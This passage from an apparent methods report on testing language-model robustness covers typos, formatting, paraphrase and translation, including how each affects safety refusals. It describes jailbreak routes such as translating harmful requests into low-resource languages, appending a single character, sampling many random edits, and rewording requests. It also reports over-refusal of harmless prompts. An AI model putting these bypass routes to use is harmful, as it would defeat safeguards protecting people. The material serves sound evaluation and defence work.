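Discarding invalid versions can make perturbation families harder to compare, because one family may lose more of its hardest base prompts than another. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) generated 5,673 altered math problems and rejected 1,200 of them with automatic checks. The remaining problems included 818 formatting changes but only 573 paraphrases. The simplest fix is to compare families only on base prompts that have a valid version in every family.

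### Giving each family the same number of attempts

A family with more tries has more chances to produce a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, with attack success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the testers had drawn 392 answers per request and counted a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful. For the other they had drawn a single answer. If a request has a prompt risk of just 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 is

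1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

To make the comparison fair, testers can give the unaltered base prompt as many attempts as the perturbed prompts get. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Part of the 83% arose because some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

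Reporting only the largest drop in each family can also make families with more kinds of change look more damaging, because they have more chances to produce a large drop. The main results table in *Brittlebench* reports results this way, with six kinds of word-level change and three kinds of paraphrase. By this measure, GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to word-level changes and 5.7 to paraphrases. Its average losses were 5.5 and 5.0, so most of the gap disappears. For Claude Opus 4.5, the averages still differ clearly (3.2 against 0.1). Readers can check this only if the study gives the details. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, includes the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them in the minimum a study should publish.

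### Grading the strength of the change

A comparison of typos with paraphrases also depends on how many typos there are. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase medical cases while changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. On one question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14%. A light version of one family can therefore look safer than a heavy version of another only because it is weaker. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make. If making one family milder reverses the order of two families, the original ranking was due to their difference in strength.

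Golsefid's framework grades seven perturbation families on a five-level scale. Six families leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra length and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the problem. For most families, a program calculates the fraction of characters that changed and uses it to assign the level. If the generator aimed for level 3 but produced a level 2 change, the test counts as level 2.

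The framework's main summary is the Collapse Point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

CP = min{k : acc(L_k) < 0.80 × acc(L_0)}

Golsefid tested four older models on 100 grade-school math problems and set the baseline by asking each unaltered problem three times. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed under paraphrase, noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra length. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, but the two stronger models did so only at level 5, while GPT-4o mini did so at level 2.

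These levels allow comparisons within a family but not between families. Each family has its own cutoffs, so level 3 for typos is not the same amount of change as level 3 for paraphrases. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the instruction is, and for unanswerable questions, the five levels are five different types of question. Averaging across families at the same level can therefore mislead. For example, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 65% at level 5, largely because level 5 includes the questions with an impossible premise, which the model almost never recognized.

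It makes more sense to plot a curve for each family, from mild to severe, and mark the range that real users or attackers produce than to compare families by a single measure of how much the text changed. Deleting "fake" from the request for a fake doctor's note scores about 0.04 on Golsefid's scale from 0 to 1, but it changes what the prompt requests. Translation can change almost every character without changing the request.

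### Using one judge and checking it on every family

Using the same judge throughout removes one obvious source of differences, but the judge may still be more accurate on some families than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of its errors as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% on average. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of acceptable replies for one system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the other. The judge's TPR and FPR can also differ between two perturbation families, because garbled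 or translated prompts often get unusual replies.

False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies will give a rate of about 4%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, covering plain harmful requests and four attack methods. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy depended on the attack and the model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

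Those figures describe difficult cases, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out most easy refusals and can't be used to estimate how many failures that judge missed. For a release test, people should label a random sample of replies from each family, including replies the judge passed.

Scoring answers by fixed rules can make a model seem much more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. With a standard automatic scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When a model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Wording still mattered for individual questions. Human annotators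 checked samples from six tests and found that all 12 templates gave the same result on only 73% of the questions.

The judge is also a language model, so its verdicts vary with sampling and with the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates the two effects by running the judge twice with identical instructions and once with reworded ones. It measures sensitivity to wording as the amount by which disagreement after rewording exceeds disagreement between the two identical runs.

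### Do deeper changes have larger effects?

In July 2026, a small team at ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers, spent five days trying to find out which kinds of change matter most. The team arranged 26 variations in tiers, from surface changes such as typos and formatting to deeper ones such as sentiment. It tested 14 models on three alignment evaluations, for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered every base prompt 20 times and every variation four times.

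The team expected deeper changes to have larger effects but found no such pattern. More capable models were not consistently steadier either. In the sycophancy test, nearly all models' results changed more under the variations than when the test was simply repeated, and the same was true of most models in the other two tests. So wording probably had some effect, but the size and direction of that effect differed across models and evaluations.

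The study was too small to show that depth doesn't matter. To make room for the repeats, the team used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. With two base prompts, each variation has eight answers per model and the baseline has 40. If the model misbehaves about half the time, the difference between them has a standard error of about 19 points, so a single variation would have to shift the result by nearly 40 points to be distinguishable from chance. Many models also had baseline scores close to 0 or 1, so their scores could move very little in one direction. The team chose the tiers by hand, so some "deep" changes may have been weaker than some shallow ones. With 26 variations, 14 models and three evaluations, there are 1,092 comparisons, of which about 55 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

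A shallow change to a particular prompt can have a large effect on a model's behavior. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested models on an insider-trading scenario. Paraphrasing or reformatting the scenario moved three of the models from never breaking the law to breaking it 70 to 88% of the time. Because this result comes from a single scenario, it can't show how large such effects usually are.

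To estimate a variation's average effect more precisely, a tester needs more base prompts, not just more answers to the same ones. If the true effect varies across base prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over two prompts has a standard error of at least 14 points, however many answers the tester samples. With 100 base prompts and enough answers to each, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

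## Typos, formatting changes and paraphrase

Much of the variation in the prompts a model receives is unintentional. Users hit the wrong key, paste text with odd line breaks, or ask a common question in words the test writer didn't think of. Testers can imitate all of this with little effort, and the failures they find affect ordinary users directly.

### Ways to generate typos

The simplest generator picks characters at random and replaces, deletes, inserts or swaps them. It produces many errors that a person wouldn't type, such as "doc%or" for "doctor". A keyboard-based generator makes only the errors people tend to make when typing. A damage-seeking generator chooses which words to misspell using the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change to each token would affect the output. It then tries several typos and keeps the one that most harms the model's performance. Its results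 show what an attacker with access to the model's weights could do, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles typos from a user in a hurry.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, which generates typos based on keyboard layouts for 12 languages. The tester sets the number of typos as a share of the word count. MulTypo picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. Within the word, it places typos more often in later letters, where people make more mistakes. It then replaces a letter with a neighbor on that language's keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters that are typed with different hands. After each typo, it halves the word's chance of being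 picked again. It doesn't alter numbers, because changing a number in a math problem would change the right answer.

To check whether the errors looked human, the researchers showed people 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 15 with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. On average, English speakers judged 10 of the MulTypo sentences natural and 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic.

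Typos that look natural can still be too gentle. Zhao and colleagues also gave one model, Gemma 3 4B, math problems with misspellings taken from Wikipedia's edit history. With typos in 40% of the words, it scored 42.7% under MulTypo, 36.2% under the Wikipedia errors and 26.0% under errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. The model scored higher with MulTypo than with either alternative in 12 of their 15 comparisons, although they describe MulTypo's effect as generally lying between the other two. The Wikipedia errors may be too harsh, because some replace a word with one that means something else. A developer with access to its own traffic can avoid the problem by copying the kinds and rates of errors its users make.

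### Why one wrong letter matters

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer usually has to split a misspelled word into smaller pieces. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token. With an extra "s" it can become two, and the second, "sembly", is so rare in training text that some models may handle it poorly.

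Tokenizers differ in how much a typo changes the way they split a word. According to *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choice affects models, tokenizers that store many complete words tend to be more vulnerable to typos. Those that use smaller pieces split a misspelled word much as they would split the correct one.

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from six English benchmarks. They altered the questions in 17 ways modeled on typing and dictation, and added two control changes. Accuracy suffered less when more of the original tokens survived, with a correlation of 0.79 between the share of surviving tokens and the change in accuracy. The share of new tokens in the altered question mattered much less.

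Broken tokens can't be the whole explanation, though. When typos changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, while swapping or doubling letters lowered it by only 2.4. Swapped letters break tokens too, so models may be able to recover a word as long as all its letters are still there. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) adds further evidence from experiments that present correctly spelled text in unusual token splits, such as one character at a time. Models with only basic pretraining produced incoherent text, but models further trained to follow instructions coped. A finished chat model can therefore often handle an unfamiliar split, at least when no letters are missing or wrong.

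### How much accuracy typos cost

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. Typos in 10% of the words lowered the instruction-tuned models' average scores by 4 to 10% of their original value, depending on model family and size. Math scores fell most. The Qwen models' average fell from about 40% to 27% when the typo rate reached 70%. A 10% typo rate barely affected their ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding more solved examples to the prompt often raised scores but did not make the models less sensitive to typos.

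The losses varied by language. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models scored slightly higher in English than they did without typos, but lost 12% of their score in Russian and 11% in Bengali. The Qwen models lost 6% in English and 17% in Bengali. A developer that tests typos only in English could therefore underestimate the problem for many of its users.

The English results from Hu and colleagues also suggest that models tolerate a few typos well. Accuracy stayed flat until errors reached about 12% of the words, then fell, and on grade-school math it was 30 to 40 points lower once every word had an error. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Accuracy fell about twice as much with three errors in each of 20% of the words as with one error in each of 50%, presumably because the surrounding words help a reader recover a word with one wrong letter but not one that is mostly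 wrong. Typos affect stronger models too. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the exam-style test MMLU by about 2%.

A tester can easily mistake noise for an effect this small. Hu and colleagues sent the same clean questions twice at temperature 0, and 7.5% of the answers still changed between right and wrong. They attribute this to small numerical differences that arise when the software processes prompts in batches.

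### Typing and dictation

More and more people dictate to models instead of typing, and some dictation tools have a language model clean up the text before sending it. In tests by Hu and colleagues, typing errors lowered accuracy by 3.0% of its original value on average, and simulated dictation lowered it by 9.7%. This gap appeared when the model had to construct an answer, as in math and programming, but not on multiple-choice questions.

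Much of the 9.7% drop comes from one of the six dictation changes, in which a model compresses what the speaker said into a short, textbook-like question. Compression caused a 24.1% drop, compared with an average of 6.8% for the other five. Some of that drop is not due to the tested model, because compression can remove facts needed for the answer. Among questions that a judge considered unchanged in meaning, the drop from compression was 14.9%. A language model created the spoken-style text from written questions, without any real speech, so the results leave out speech recognition errors.

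Filler words explain little of the drop in performance. Adding "um" and "like" to a written question lowered performance somewhat, but deleting them from the imitated speech recovered none of the loss. The changed sentence structure caused most of the drop, so testing with imitated speech is more like testing with paraphrase than with typos.

Reasoning seems to help with typos in particular. Hu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3 8B, on 164 math problems with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. Reasoning removed the 7.3-point loss from random letter replacements. The loss from conversational speech fell only slightly, from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the loss from compression grew from 27.0 points to 33.5. A model that reasons can work out a misspelled word from its context, but it can't recover a number that a summary left out. One model on one test is weak evidence, and the researchers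 warn against applying their figures to much stronger commercial systems. Still, typo results from older models that don't reason probably overstate the problem for current ones.

### Typos and refusals

Small changes like these can affect safety as well as accuracy. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?* (2026), Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made small changes, including typos and paraphrases, to harmful requests and sent them to several open models. The changes turned some safe responses into unsafe ones and some unsafe responses into refusals.

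Typos could plausibly make a model either more or less likely to help with a harmful request. If safety training has taught a model to react to particular words, misspelling them could weaken the reaction while leaving the request easy to understand. Heavier typos could also hide what the user wants, so that a model that would have helped no longer can. The second change lowers the measured failure rate without making the model safer, because the user can correct the spelling and try again. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask the model to restate the misspelled request. If the restatement is correct, the typos didn't hide the meaning.

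Typos can also make a model needlessly cautious. *E-Bench* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 2-chat 7B received a harmless request for search queries about coding. When three words in the request were misspelled, the model warned the user against offensive language and suggested queries about mental health. A judge looking only for refusals would have passed this reply, even though it gave no help with coding. A refusal test therefore needs typos in its harmless prompts as well as its harmful ones, and its judge should check whether the user got what they asked for.

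### Formatting changes

Formatting covers capital letters, spacing, line breaks and the marks that separate parts of a prompt. Users change some of it when they type in lowercase or paste from another program. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, removing capitals and punctuation reduced accuracy by 2.7%, about as much as swapping adjacent letters did. But application developers choose most of the formatting, because their software wraps the user's text in a fixed template.

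Sclar and colleagues found large effects of formatting, though Hua and colleagues showed that rigid scoring can exaggerate them. According to *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Sclar and colleagues also found that the best format for one model often isn't the best for another. A template tuned for last year's model may therefore suit its successor badly, so a developer should run release tests with the template it will actually use. How to reduce this sensitivity is still a research topic. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods for doing so on eight models and 52 tasks.

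Refusals can depend on formatting too. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that adding one character to the end of the input made most of the open models they tested produce harmful output with very high probability. They explain that in training text the character often comes just before a list or another formatted answer, so it makes the model more likely to write one, and this tendency outweighs the training to refuse. The models are old, but the finding matters for release tests because a bug in the software that assembles prompts could add a stray character by accident.

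### Writing and checking paraphrases

No simple rule generates paraphrases, so testers usually write them with a language model and then check the results. Each paraphrase should keep the meaning of the original request, and the paraphrases should differ enough from one another to be worth testing.

It can be hard to check that a rewording leaves the right answer unchanged. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which tracks whether each rewording helps or hurts a model, includes a math problem about the total thickness of four books. When part of the problem was reworded as a question, the model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The right answer was still 188 mm, but a checker has to work through the reworded problem to be sure of that.

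A model asked to reword a harmful request neutrally may drop the words that made the intent plain, so a checker should compare the original and the paraphrase on purpose and level of detail requested, as well as topic.

Who writes the paraphrases also affects what an average over them means. Language models write fluent, complete sentences, while many users type fragments. If a tester generates ten paraphrases with a model and weights them equally, the mix of wordings probably won't match the mix in real use. To estimate everyday reliability, a developer could instead group real prompts with the same meaning and count how often each wording occurs.

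### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustAlpacaEval, an early benchmark built on paraphrases, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took ordinary user requests from an existing test and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then reviewed the paraphrases and corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. A judge compared each model's replies with GPT-4's and estimated the probability that the model's were better, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good.

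Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% on the original requests and 29.2% on average over all 11 wordings. It scored 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. Users who happened to word everything well would have found the model about as good as GPT-4. Larger Llama models had better average scores but were no less sensitive to wording.

Part of that range would appear even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of 11 noisy scores tends to be well below the average (by about 1.6 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed). Scoring 11 replies to the original wording would show how much of the range comes from noise.

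Cao and colleagues also looked for wordings that were bad for every model and found almost none. The three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for 13%. If each model's worst wording were random, these figures would be about 1% and 9%. So the worst wordings may be specific to each model, or many of them may have been worst by chance. Either way, a developer can't rely on the wordings its last model handled worst to reveal the next model's weak points.

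### Ordinary rewordings of harmful requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how paraphrasing changes prompt risk, rather than whether a single reply failed. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to write 25 paraphrases of each of 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without telling it to make the requests more likely to succeed. Grok-3 refused to reword four, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the prompt risk of every version with a method that needs far fewer samples than asking repeatedly.

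The estimated risk for the same request often varied by several orders of magnitude depending on its wording. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. A tester who sent each model the original wording a hundred times would most likely have seen only safe answers.

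Nobody can confirm an estimate of 1 in a million without millions of samples, so the smallest figures are uncertain. The high ones are easy to check. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Same requests, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
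| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

Both columns are based on the same number of answers per request, so extra sampling at this stage doesn't explain the gap. Choosing the riskiest of 25 paraphrases deliberately gives the second column an advantage, because the comparison is meant to show how high the risk can get with ordinary wordings.

Some of the paraphrases may have been easier to answer because they made milder requests. Angell and colleagues call them generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of their published examples are not. In one, a user who wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund asks only for help with a payment dispute. In another, a plan to beat up a neighbor becomes a plan to "physically confront" him. The researchers don't report how much of the change in risk came from such cases. All five models were also small, open models that don't reason before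 answering, so the effect could be quite different in size in current commercial models.

Such uneven risk also makes averages unstable. Suppose 24 paraphrases of a request each have a risk of 1 in a million and a 25th has a risk of 19%. The average is about 0.8%, but a tester who had written only the first 24 would report an average about 7,600 times lower.

### Related questions nobody designed as attacks

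People don't always ask for something harmful directly, and a model that refuses the direct request may answer a related one. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 harmful requests. Each was used to generate about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions, many of which contained details that the original lacked. As with Grok-3's paraphrases, the instructions to the model writing the questions didn't mention getting past a refusal.

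GPT-4o, one of the models tested, refused all 100 original requests on the first try. Even with 100 tries each, only three ever produced an unsafe answer. But for 67 of the requests, at least one paraphrase succeeded, and for 89 at least one related question did. The paraphrases had ten times as many tries as the originals, but that can't explain the whole difference. If 3% of requests fail within 100 tries, the share that fail within 1,000 should be at most about

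1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The average success rates were much lower. About 22 of every 1,000 paraphrases and 36 of every 1,000 related questions succeeded against GPT-4o. A test with one paraphrase per request would have shown a failure rate of about 2%.

With this many tries, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would find at least one "success" for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Requiring at least ten successes per request is more reliable. Paraphrases reached ten for 38 of the requests, and related questions did for 68. In a separate test of GPT-4, the researchers sent each prompt four times and counted it as a success only if at least three replies were unsafe. By that standard, paraphrases succeeded for 41% of the requests and related questions for 82%.

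Related questions are also harder to interpret than paraphrases. A narrower question may have an answer that is less harmful or that anyone could find in a textbook, so answering it isn't necessarily the failure that the original request was meant to test for. A developer using this method has to decide for each question whether the model should have refused. The models tested are from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates don't measure how today's models would respond. The method is still useful because a model that has learned to refuse a well-known test set may not have learned to refuse related questions.

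### What these tests can support

Testing with typos at the rate found in real traffic gives a fair estimate of how much accuracy users lose to them, provided the sample covers the languages they write in. Formatting tests can show whether the production template is a safe choice for the new model. The more closely paraphrases match what people write, the better the average result over them reflects everyday reliability.

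For refusals, these families work best as an early sign of trouble. If a model's answers to a harmful request vary more across paraphrases than across repeats of the original, its refusal depends partly on the wording, and the developer should pass that request to people who will search for a wording that works. The test can't put an upper limit on the risk. If 1% of all reasonable wordings of a request get an unsafe answer every time, the chance that 25 randomly chosen wordings include none of them is

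0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%

A clean result on 25 paraphrases is therefore compatible with a request that fails every time for anyone who finds the right words.

Harmless-looking edits also become an attack when someone tries many of them and keeps the one that works. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly altered each of 450 harmful prompts 25 times, usually changing about 5% of the characters. This raised the attack success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points over the unaltered prompts in the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Each unaltered prompt had only one try, at temperature 0, so some of the gain came from having more attempts, but random edits sometimes still helped when the models sampled their answers. Best-of-N attacks use the same idea with many more attempts.

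## Translation and multilingual prompts

Most people who write to a model in Swahili or Bengali are using their own language, but a few translate a harmful request, hoping that safety training done mostly in English won't apply. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, called these the unintentional and intentional scenarios. An ordinary user's risk depends on the failure rate in their own language, while an attacker can pick whichever language works best.

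### The early findings

In 2023, it was easy to get around GPT-4's refusals by translating a harmful request into a low-resource language (one with little text online). In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and the answers back into English. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the instructions in English, less than 7% in each of Italian, Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. It complied with 79% of the instructions in at least one of four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was capable enough in these languages to give harmful answers, but its safety training had not carried over to them.

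Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, producing a test set called MultiJail. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The researchers also imitated an attacker by adding a well-known English jailbreak text to the prompts, which raised the rate to 28% in English and 41% on average in the other languages.

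Translation alone seems to work less well on newer models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 MultiJail prompts to seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek's model had a jailbreak rate above 10%, with 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski compare this with ChatGPT's 83% rate in Swahili in 2023, but that test also added jailbreak text to the prompts. Without it, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was at most 17%, so the improvement is much smaller than it appears from that comparison.

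### Separating the language from the request

A high failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weak in general, that models are weak in Swahili, or that a few prompts cause trouble in translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They sent the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, many of them smaller, cheaper versions. They ran most models at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded.

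The researchers analyzed the grades with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It takes a table of students' right and wrong answers and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the model configurations are the students, and a safe response counts as a right answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the configuration's overall robustness.
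- δ adjusts that robustness for one language, since a model may be unusually strong or weak in it.
- β is the difficulty of the request, meaning how hard it is for models to respond to it safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty of the language, which applies to every request and every model.
- τ is the extra gap for one request in one language, after the other terms have explained what they can.
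- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, the request has a difficulty of 0, α is 1 and δ is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has a difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this request also has an extra gap of 2 in Swahili, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. Most of the drop comes from the gap specific to this request, so the translation is worth checking for errors before attributing the drop to Swahili in general.

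The data alone can't separate the effects of γ and τ. If every request fails more often in Swahili, the language could be harder, or every request could have its own gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore set γ, δ and τ to zero in English and assumed that most gaps in other languages are small. They also chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages, and held their gaps close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when gaps ran in both directions. When half the requests had a gap in the same direction, the method chose worse anchors than random selection would have. The estimated gaps are therefore better for finding suspicious prompts than for measuring exactly how much harm translation does.

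The predictive model can predict results in a language it has not seen. With one language held out, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a prediction based only on each configuration's overall failure rate scored 0.70. For a new family of language models, the simpler method of looking up how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language scored slightly higher than the predictive model (0.863 against 0.834). A developer with a new language model could use this lookup to decide where to test most.

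### When English is the weakest language

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five Claude configurations from Anthropic. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from the earlier studies. Because different settings of one model tend to behave alike, comparing models at one standard setting each gives a better idea of how common the reversal is. On that basis, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English.

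Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension of Bengali doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of cases, and removing these changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. This supports the general finding, but eight Grok configurations no longer did worst in English, and eight OpenAI configurations now did. The configurations answered these prompts only once, so some of the changes may be noise. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that its model's worst language on one test set will be the worst on another. Zhang and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal.

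Answers to the same prompt also varied more in low-resource languages. A tester who can run extra samples should run them in those languages.

### The same requests in 60 languages

A model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) uses templates to avoid such refusals. A language model puts labeled blanks in place of the words that make an English prompt harmful, translates the rest, and fills the blanks in the target language. Some fillings are harmful in a general way, some name local groups, institutions or events, and some make the request harmless. The team produced about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages from 200 English requests. A second test set covers 44 languages.

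The table shows results for six of the open models on the first set, with every language counting equally.

| Model | Failure rate, English template | Translated | With local details | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
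| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |

Testing only in English would have made Olmo look as safe as Qwen. Llama's failure rate fell from 13.0% on the original English requests to 5.3% after translation. Most of that drop came when the team turned the requests into templates, and translation accounted for the rest.

The averages hide large differences between languages. Olmo's failure rate was 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. Llama's was only 0.4% in Dutch, but Llama also refused 28% of harmless Dutch prompts, compared with 0.7% of harmless English ones. Its low failure rate in Dutch may therefore come from refusing Dutch prompts too often in general.

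Replacing American details with local ones lowered the failure rate for most models but exposed different failures. When only these details changed and the wording stayed fixed, fewer than half of the requests that failed with either local or American details failed with both. A tester who uses only translated American examples will miss some of the failures that local details expose.

Language models did nearly all the translating and checking. Native or fluent speakers reviewed samples in ten European languages and Chinese, so their review did not cover Bengali or Yoruba. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so the refusal rates in the last column are probably too high.

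Many people also mix languages in one sentence. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated either the opening of a request ("write a script that can") or the harmful part, leaving the rest in English. With Spanish, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 14 points depending on which part was translated, while GPT-5.4-mini's differed by less than 2. A report on mixed-language prompts should therefore state which part was in which language.

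### When the translation changes the request

A mistranslation can look like a safety failure. One MultiJail prompt is a question about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version is about how to warm the car up. Answering that question is harmless, yet the judge counted 57% of the answers as unsafe. Another Bengali translation turned a question about dealing drugs to children into one about selling them medicine.

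A single bad prompt can distort a broader conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps between languages cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. However, the hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. The other theft entries among the 100 largest gaps average about 2.1, slightly less than the discrimination entries. Mistranslation may not explain all seven, because the gap was nearly as large in Thai, and the study doesn't list the Thai version as a severe mistranslation.

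A bad translation can also hide a failure, because a model can't give harmful help with a request that makes no sense. When Yong and colleagues asked for a hacking script, GPT-4 sometimes took "script" to mean the text of a play. About two-thirds of its answers in Hmong and Guarani were neither refusals nor harmful. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern "robustness-by-failure", having found that attacks succeeded less often in several low-resource languages even though refusals did not increase. As with heavy typos, the model is no safer, because an attacker can try again with a better translation.

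Testers can catch both errors by counting refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately in each language. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports refusals and harmful answers separately, while *Minionese* (2026) counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, including nonsense.

### Human or machine translation

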